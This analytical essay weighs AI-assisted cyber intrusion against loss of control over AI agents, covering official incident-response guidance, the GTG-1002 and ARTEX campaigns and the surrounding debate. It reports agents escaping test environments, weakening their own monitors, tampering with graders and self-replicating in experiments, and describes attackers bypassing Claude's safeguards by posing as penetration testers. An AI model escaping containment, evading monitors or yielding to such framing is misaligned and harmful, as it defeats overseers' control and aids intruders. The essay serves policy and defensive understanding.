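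Nobody can measure a chance that small by observation. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of a decade without a loss of control is about 99.0 per cent. If it is 0.01 per cent a year, the probability is about 99.9 per cent. Ten years without a loss of control would therefore give an official almost no basis for choosing between the two figures. It would take more than 3,000 such years before the record was twenty times more likely under the lower figure than under the higher one.

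The real comparison is less certain than this example suggests. The example holds the chance steady, whereas the argument from speed is that the chance is rising. The loss of 1,000 is also a guess, and halving it would produce a tie. Although the arithmetic can't show that an official is wrong to put intruders first, it does show that an official who does so because intrusions happen constantly has ignored how large the losses would be.

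### Replies, and how the worried side answers

A critic may object that this kind of arithmetic can justify anything. If the loss is a million and the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is again 1.0, so anyone with a frightening enough story can claim an agency's budget. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and an official who assigns that outcome a small probability and a huge loss could use the same arithmetic to conclude instead that America should speed up.

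Amodei favours precautions small enough to defend without assuming an enormous hypothetical loss. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticises people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Business Standard, Anthropic was prepared, on its own, to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research better ones. Rediff reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

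But a delay of a few weeks is enough only if developers can make the risk very small through careful work, as Amodei believes. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement of 18 November, also attacks the company for taking too much risk. If these critics are right, a few weeks is far too little, and adequate measures would be much more burdensome. Anyone proposing them would then have to answer the objection about tiny probabilities.

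Forecasts of takeover also lack a base rate, a record of how often similar things have happened. An insurer can price a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. Amodei concedes the point. In his January essay, which Lawfare quotes, he says he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" but that people still have to plan. He also wants a search for evidence that could point to safety as well as danger. This is honest, but it means he cannot supply the probability that the calculation needs.

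People who hold this view watch for early signs of danger, such as the share of research that AI leads or the number of agents that escape their test environments. Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its findings, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Thezvi says that developers have granted less access than they promised. Even complete access would show only whether the danger was growing, not how likely it was, but that would still be much better than waiting for a disaster.

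Some researchers would put the probability far lower. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that today's language models will ever reach human-level intelligence and has compared AI's intelligence to a cat's, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. If he is right, machines that outwit governments are a remote prospect. He may still be wrong about the nearer danger of a destructive botnet, which requires skill at breaking into computers but little general intelligence.

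Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, is more worried that alarm about AI will draw attention away from other problems. He agrees that letting AI run the development of its successors with little human oversight is a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. But he thinks fear of AI self-improvement has spread well beyond that case, and that people now overlook the harm to economic growth, national security and the ability to compete with other countries. An agency has only so many skilled people, so assigning analysts to study runaway AI leaves fewer to look for spies.

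Amodei's proposals only partly avoid this conflict. Developers would bear most of the cost of evaluators and waiting periods, but his plan also calls for coordination with China, which would need diplomats, a way to verify compliance, and willing governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

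Because attention is limited, the larger danger also need not get the larger budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team could cut the yearly loss from intrusion from 0.5 to 0.4, or the yearly loss from uncontrolled AI from 1.0 to 0.95. The team would do twice as much good by working on intrusion, even though loss of control is the bigger danger. People who want to give loss of control higher priority therefore have to show that agencies can do something useful about it.

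Critics also question Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, complained that the company warns of catastrophe but races ahead anyway, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called its June proposal for a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric before a share sale. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes both. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set. Fortune (2026) noted that in February the company had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

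Anthropic denies that it is trying to hold back rivals, and the delays it announced in November make the description "cost-free" harder to defend. Even if the company has a stake in the matter, it could still be right about the danger. Its motives matter mainly because so much of the evidence on self-improvement comes from its own records, some of which it withholds.

The most practical objection to this view is that hostile people are already doing harm. Nobody who holds the view denies this, and Amodei includes criminals and terrorists among his own reasons for caution. He argues that work on alignment has to start early because the problem can't be solved at short notice, whereas agencies can put more people on a ransomware gang next month. He also thinks the two kinds of work overlap, since he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against both carelessly built AI and AI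 in malicious hands.

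## The view that both are one security problem

An electricity company can stop an AI agent from copying its customer database without knowing why the agent tried. A criminal may have slipped an instruction into a document the agent read, or the agent may have tried it on its own while working on another task. Either way, the attempt fails if the agent's account has no right to open the database. People who hold the third view think most network defence works against both causes, so an agency can start on it before deciding which danger is greater.

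### The agent as an insider

Employers already face a similar problem with insiders, people who might misuse their legitimate access. Suppose an engineer sends the plans of a substation to a stranger. A foreign spy may have bribed her, a fake message from her manager may have deceived her, or she may resent her employer. An AI agent can go wrong in roughly corresponding ways. Somebody may have planted a hidden loyalty in the model during training, text on a web page may have misled the agent (prompt injection), or training may have left it with aims its operators never intended.

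CISA updated its guide to insider threats in 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026), a good programme identifies the most valuable assets, assesses the risk each insider poses, and controls access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm. Access control applies to AI agents almost unchanged because it does not depend on motive. CISA does not seem to have had agents in mind, because the guide's material on AI is about people using it to deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

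Other parts of the programme are harder to apply to AI agents. CISA advises employers to work directly with people who may be drifting towards harm and to deter them. A manager can notice that an engineer is angry or in debt, and the engineer knows she could go to prison, but an agent has no debts or career to lose. CISA, NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries warned in their May guidance on agents that governance designed for people may not work well for agents, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

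A company may also run hundreds of copies of one model, and a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, whereas one engineer's grievance is little evidence about her colleagues. However, the company can test an agent as often as it likes, record its every command and switch it off without notice, which employees would not accept.

### The joint guidance of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA applied much of this thinking to AI developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, took part through its AI centre. The agencies published the document on 16 October, after several developers' agents had escaped from test environments that summer. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little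 human supervision.

The agencies want developers to apply least privilege to each agent, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop it quickly. Developers should also have shutdown policies that cover monitoring failures as well as agent misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also want independent auditors to assess the controls, and senior executives to let a training run or test start or restart only if they are satisfied with the risk.

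*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, expects these voluntary practices to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. That would help Clayton's plan to hold developers responsible, since courts would have a standard to judge them by.

The agencies say that the summer's incidents "highlight the importance of traditional cybersecurity principles" but introduce "novel considerations". The first half looks right. NSA had recently published advice on defending networks against human intruders who use AI, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) lists its main points: keeping an inventory of the network, requiring a second proof of identity, installing fixes, separating parts of the network and monitoring all of it. Restricted movement and constant monitoring appear in both the agencies' document and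 NSA's advice. A second proof of identity does less against an AI agent, because the company itself logged the agent in.

The agencies say the novel part comes from agents' ability to act on their own and their skill at breaking into computers. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently". Their advice on recovery departs further from ordinary practice because repairing a model, unlike resetting a stolen password, can make the problem worse. After an incident during training, developers should avoid any repair that reinforces the behaviour or makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Correcting a model only when a monitor catches it could teach it to evade the monitor, much as an agent can learn to tamper with its grader.

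The agencies do not fully merge the two dangers, however. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition therefore excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection or by a model deliberately backdoored with hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. A control incident originates in an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted.

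NIST may extend this separation to its main incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, instead list both deliberate attacks and unintentional failures under one heading, "AI incident".

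Separate categories are useful once investigators know the cause of an incident, because the repair depends on the cause. The company can delete a planted instruction, but a fault in the model may require more training or a different model. In the first hour, the company may know only that an agent is opening files it shouldn't. The third view is strongest at this stage, because the company should cut off the agent's access whatever the cause.

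In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga makes the related complaint that the guidance leaves out hijacked agents and is not addressed to the organisations that stray agents break into. The agencies ask developers to notify those organisations, which helps somewhat, but a notice usually arrives after the damage.

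### Whether established controls are enough

A month before the guidance came out, several security practitioners argued that known methods could largely contain agents. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the break-ins seriously but thought people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He conceded that this would sacrifice some capability and speed.

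Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also called the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, agreed that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax" and added that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do".

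There is good evidence for the charge of negligence. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that cybersecurity experts have said the summer's test environments lacked both the technical controls and the outside monitoring that the agencies now recommend. The break-ins therefore do not show whether established controls work against agents, since nobody had properly tried them.

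Negligence also explains the agents' escape better than it explains their attacks on other people's computers. Misra says training had rewarded the behaviour, which is close to Amodei's worry about what training produces. They disagree about whether to call such an agent "rogue", but a company that finds one in its network has the same problem either way.

Several of the world's richest AI developers made similar mistakes in the same summer. The claim that AI "can be controlled" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, particularly if controls slow a developer down while its rivals carry on. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Experts in Johnson's October article recommend combining human oversight, technical controls and AI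 monitoring.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, had said that people could not unplug an advanced model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made the boldest of the practitioners' claims when he replied that there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild. He said the models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which exist almost only in data centres.

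This is a strong objection to Coxon's picture of thousands of ordinary computers, but "zero" goes too far. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that an agent might arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware without the knowledge of the people paying for it. Smaller models also need much less computing power. On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model). These models could do many of the individual tasks needed to copy themselves and spread across a simplified test network, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic said models of this size might do so reliably by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

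Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, had dismissed Amodei's prediction of an internet-wide botnet as "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the botnet would work, persist or evade the police. The October experiments supply part of that explanation. Martin still saw no security crisis in running a small model on cheap televisions, and he detected some "vendor exaggeration". He has a point, since a simplified network differs greatly from the internet, where people would fight back. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the chance that models will spread by themselves is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", which seems about right.

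Agents also expose gaps in the controls. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants found that ordinary monitoring may miss a prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised action, and that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that works through several online services. NIST warns in its report that response methods designed for conventional software "may fracture" when organisations apply them to AI. The Japanese government's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, also considers existing methods inadequate when nobody can observe the reasons for a system's decisions.

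These findings give the practitioners less reason to trust established controls, but they support the view that intrusion and machine takeover are one security problem. An agent that works through several online services is hard to contain whether an attacker hijacked it or it strayed on its own.

Speed affects both cases too. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos says an AI-run attack presents "nothing new to defend against" but leaves much less time to respond. If a person has to approve every response, it may come too late to stop the attack. This is presumably why the agencies want some shutdowns to be automatic.

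### How one danger can become the other

The theft of an AI model can lead to loss of control over it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards. The thieves intend to direct the model, but they may understand it less well than its developer, who can no longer monitor it or shut it down. If the model begins attacking targets the thieves never chose, the theft has led to an uncontrolled system. People who worry only about runaway AI therefore still have a reason to keep spies out of AI companies.

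An attacker who hijacks an agent may also lose control of it. He can plant an instruction and leave, and the agent works out the remaining steps and may do more than he wanted. To the victim, this looks much like an agent that went wrong without an attacker.

A hidden loyalty planted in training is even harder to classify. A model might work faithfully until it handles documents about a certain country, then quietly give bad advice. The person who planted the loyalty is a hostile actor, but the operator sees a system acting against the operator's intentions. Investigators might never find out whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by accident.

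An AI agent can also create openings for criminals. The agencies tell developers that after an incident they should look for hidden ways back into the network. If an agent left one for its own later use, a ransomware gang that found it could use it too.

### Where the defences differ

The third view works best for defences that restrict actions and is less helpful for those that depend on a person's fears or a model's training. In the table, "safety training" means training a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions.

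| Defence | Against hostile people | Against an AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps intruders away from valuable systems | Keeps the agent away from outside systems |
| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen account can do | Limits what the agent can do |
| Logging | Helps trace the intruder | Records the agent's actions, though perhaps not the reasons |
| Deterrence | Works on some people and governments | No direct effect on the agent, but may make its developer more careful |
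| Prosecution | Can stop a criminal within reach of the law | Reaches only the people responsible |
| Safety training | Makes a model harder to misuse, unless the attacker can remove the training | Deals with the cause, if it works |
| Secrecy about models | Hinders thieves and attackers | Little direct help, and hinders auditors |
| Outside audit | Can find weaknesses before intruders do | Tests the developer's claims about control |

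Isolation, least privilege and logging help protect against both intruders and misbehaving AI agents, and refinements to these controls tend to serve both purposes too. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure warns in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that an attacker who alters an AI system's logs can destroy the audit trail. The Mitiga executive says agents have weakened their own monitors. A company can address both problems by keeping its records where neither the intruder nor the agent can change them.

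Deterrence and safety training require more of a choice between countering hostile actors and preventing machine takeover. The threat of arrest or sanctions deters only people and governments. Safety training acts directly on the AI system but does nothing about a criminal who uses a different model. An agency that spends its whole budget on defences that work against both dangers will neglect deterrence and safety training.

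The two aims conflict over secrecy. A developer that says little about its models gives thieves less information to use, but Wright points out that auditors need to see the training data, how the models changed and what they did in use. Critics quoted in Johnson's October article complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups for outside checks. Using more auditors would address that complaint, but each one with access to the models is another insider a spy could bribe or deceive.

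## How much AI helps intruders

AI might help intruders work faster and attack more targets, or it might get them into systems they could not otherwise enter. If it only adds speed and scale, Obama was right that the problem is "not conceptually different" from existing cybersecurity, and agencies mainly need to do the same work better. If it gives intruders new abilities, some of that work may no longer be effective.

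Speed can change who becomes a victim, which blurs the difference between making intruders faster and giving them new skills. A gang that can attack ten companies a month will probably choose rich ones. If AI agents do most of the labour, the gang can attack hundreds, and these may include a small electricity company that attackers used to ignore. That company is worse off even though the gang has learned no new techniques.

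### The campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002, which it had detected two months earlier. The spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To get round the model's safeguards, they broke the work into small steps that looked legitimate and presented it all as routine security testing, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The deception works because the testers whom companies hire to attack their own networks ask for much the same things as criminals, and a model cannot easily check who is asking.

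Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that people chose the targets and that Anthropic estimates they worked for at most 20 minutes in the key phases, compared with several hours for Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the operators mostly told Claude to continue or stop, and sometimes asked whether it was sure. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four intrusions succeeded and that the spies stole sensitive information in some of them.

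The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour, and people may have supplied more than the remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the judgement. Somebody had to pick victims worth robbing and notice when an answer looked wrong. Claude sometimes made up passwords, for example. That kind of error wastes little of an intruder's time, because he can try the password and move on when it fails. It would matter more if the agent falsely reported that it had found nothing of value.

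Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other misuse of its models. It gave the campaign a maximum risk score of 100, although the spies had used only about as many techniques as attackers it rated medium-risk. The spies stood out because they had built software around the model that let an agent carry out one stage of an intrusion after another. By Anthropic's account, they organised the work in a new way, but what they did to their victims was fairly ordinary.

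Nearly all of this comes from one company, Anthropic. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, citing the attackers' infrastructure and other clues. Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for reporting the campaign, but asked how it had discovered the attack and identified the attackers, and which organisations they had targeted.

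The last of these questions matters most for judging how much AI helped. If the organisations breached had weak passwords and old software, a patient human would probably have got in too. If they were well defended, the campaign is much more alarming. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 depended on an Anthropic model. Anthropic could monitor how the model was used, and it ended the campaign by blocking the accounts. Within a year, intruders had a free tool that does not depend on any one developer.

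CISA calls ARTEX an agentic offensive framework, meaning software that uses language models to automate stages of a break-in. A developer in China who goes by Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He said it was for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and the software breaks the objective into smaller tasks for specialised agents. The agents use existing security tools and choose each step based on what the last one found. An ordinary scanner might only list a forgotten supplier website in a report, but ARTEX's agents can go on to look for a flaw in the website, and then for a way from there into the rest of the network. A person can watch on a control panel and intervene.

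ARTEX doesn't include an AI model, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), these models were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable safeguards when an attacker described the work as penetration testing. Attackers can also run some models on their own computers, where no company can cut off their access.

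Misuse of ARTEX had begun by August. The developer, who denied any responsibility for the crimes, removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Nobody knows how many belonged to criminals, because security staff also use the tool.

Most reporting on the AI hacking tool ARTEX relies on figures from a public notice the FBI issued on 13 November. The FBI said some intruders had gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's rights, in under three hours. Security experts pointed out that the FBI presented this as the fastest case, not an average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026).

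The notice also described attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. These institutions lacked basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login, IBTimes Australia reports, so the thefts are weak evidence that ARTEX can defeat good defences. The security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who combined ARTEX with Claude Code, according to *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026). In another Korean case, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. They had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

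### What happened to ConnectWise's customers

The FBI's notice also gives an easily misread figure for ConnectWise's customers. ConnectWise provides software that other companies use to manage and back up their computers. Its backup service had ongoing access to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, or tenants. In October intruders obtained the service's credentials and used them to sign in to customers' tenants.

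The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 of these tenants, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure counts attempts rather than confirmed breaches. The FBI used the more careful phrase "attempted authentication" in a statement in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026).

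The security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' internet address at almost 1,000 tenants, and the attackers had succeeded at more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The article adds that the full number of compromised tenants is uncertain, but several hundred break-ins through one supplier is a very serious incident.

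It is unclear how much AI helped the intruders break in. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up their scanning and password guessing, but all of their more than 151,000 login attempts, on 327 accounts at eight organisations, failed. They got into the tenants with stolen ConnectWise credentials, and nobody has said how they stole those. Huntress noticed that they went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which it took for "a script working from a target list". A competent programmer could have written such a script without a language model.

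Microsoft attributes the campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* reports that ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said his company's evidence pointed the same way. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and objected to "smears". According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*, Microsoft said most of the group's targeting had failed. But Microsoft also said the group had quickly gained lasting high-level access at many organisations.

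A second espionage group's attacks are better evidence of what the agents themselves can do. CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had started using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, all from a single controller. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work against such groups, said a person typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

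A person still chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, he gave the agents a 2022 file containing keys to its mail server, and the staff had probably not changed those keys since. The agents used them to read mailboxes and then found their way into the internal network, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents did a good deal of skilled work, but they started with keys that a person had supplied and the staff should have replaced.

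### The reported breaches of American agencies

On 24 November news organisations reported that intruders had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse open-source intelligence (information that anyone can obtain or buy). In early December the *New York Times* also linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center database and Agriculture Department systems.

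Very little of this is on the record. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not immediately respond, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA incident involved no classified information and was over. CISA came closest to official confirmation in a 30 November alert, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. But MeriTalk points out that CISA gave no number and did not name the federal agencies affected.

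The attribution to China comes from unnamed American officials who spoke to the *New York Times*. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that two people familiar with the CIA breach said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China might be responsible. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can download it and extortion gangs do. The officials may know more than they have said. The FBI's notice did not mention these breaches or blame China for them.

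Beijing denies involvement. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation". President Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," but that remark doesn't establish who was responsible.

Reports also conflict on what the intruders took. TechRadar says they copied data from the CIA system, while IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) says nobody has established what they stole, if anything. Although the material was public, the analysts' searches were not, and a foreign service that could see them would learn which governments and weapons the CIA was following, and perhaps which it was neglecting.

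The breaches seem to have relied on a fairly ordinary method rather than a new capability, surprising as it is for an intruder to get into anything belonging to the CIA. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, citing the *New York Times*, explains that tools like ARTEX flood a target with attempts to exploit known flaws that haven't been fixed. Officials and specialists found it unusual for so many intrusions to come at once and thought AI was making entry much easier, but it was unclear whether the intrusions differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier Chinese campaigns.

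### Old methods at a new speed

CISA said in the November alert that agentic offensive frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that intruders use, or the flaws they look for, but let them attack more organisations, more quickly and by more routes.

Companies that investigate break-ins mostly agree that attackers are still going after known, unfixed problems, only much faster and on a larger scale. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said this in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Meyers told Korean reporters much the same, and added that organisations can still detect and stop these attacks if they monitor their systems round the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Both men work for companies that sell protection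 and would gain from calling the threat unprecedented, so their restraint makes the finding more credible.

But CISA's sentence is about what intruders do, and a defence can fail against a familiar method if intruders carry it out fast enough. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) says some intrusions now go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes. It quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds but deciding to take an important system offline still takes an hour.

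The Russian security company Kaspersky studied attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders used another framework, CyberStrikeAI. It timed an intrusion that complicates the picture. The intruders broke in by hand, looked around for about a day, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it spread to other computers and exported a database in under an hour. Gaining control of the administrators' accounts took three to four days from the agent's installation.

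The agent completed each task very quickly, but a watchful defender still had more than two weeks to catch the intrusion. Google's analysts say current agent frameworks also sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, though the analysts expect the frameworks to become stealthier and more sophisticated.

Google also changed its assessment of how far intruders had automated their work. In September, its analysts had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November, they had found a server running a program called exploit_agent, which compared popular web software before and after a patch, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. They said this was the first time they had seen intruders automate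 both the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

Skilled people have long studied repairs in this way to find the underlying flaw, but the work took them time. A program that does it automatically leaves organisations less time to install the repair, a problem Senators Cantwell and Rounds raised in their letter. Relying on attackers to be slow is therefore a much weaker defence than it was.

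Somebody still set up the server and apparently had an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so this was not a fully autonomous break-in. In early November, Google researcher Rohit Nambiar had said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects such attacks within three to six months.

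Much of what AI produces for attackers doesn't work. After the official patches for two flaws in PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and defenders wasted time checking each one. Amazon used decoy systems to record ARTEX agents in October and November, but could not verify the successes that the agents reported on other people's computers. Estimates of the danger that rely on an attacker's own logs may therefore include break-ins that never happened.

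### Who gains most from the help

AI probably does let unskilled people carry out attacks they couldn't before. The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complicated operations against several targets at once. Nambiar called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", hackers' slang for people who use tools they could not have built. Meyers, however, considers the group sophisticated, and the disagreement shows how hard it is to judge attackers' skill when a tool carries out most of the attack.

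The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the work of government for Congress, describes a clearer case in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign that came to light in February. The attacker used old stolen credentials to get into several devices, which had weak passwords and required no second proof of identity. These methods would not have been new to a professional, but the attacker might not have managed them without AI.

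For a capable intelligence service, the gain looks more like extra staff. Meyers said Vapor Panda was already good at its work and could now go after hundreds of organisations at once. Roth thinks this removes a protection that unimportant organisations used to have. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to study unimportant organisations' old websites and home-made programs too.

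Using AI in an intrusion costs money. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which companies price model use, during a single intrusion. Some criminals avoid the expense by stealing access to other people's AI accounts. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. Amazon saw one operation use stolen access to run agents that searched for more access to steal. Cost may limit amateurs who pay their own bills, but it limits thieves and states much less.

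### Capability tests and encryption

Incidents show what attackers have chosen to do, which may be less than AI makes possible. Britain's AI Security Institute and other evaluators therefore test models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks whose weaknesses the evaluators already know. Because every model is tested on the same network, evaluators can count how many steps of an intrusion each one completes and see how quickly models are improving.

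The result means less if nobody is defending the range. An agent that makes thousands of clumsy attempts can do well there, but on a real network the same attempts might lock accounts and alert defenders. Almost 98 per cent of Storm-0940's password guessing ran into locked accounts. A range without live defenders is therefore likely to overstate the abilities of the noisy agents that attackers have now. It can also understate a model's usefulness, since a model that is no better at breaking into one network may still help an attacker try 200. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

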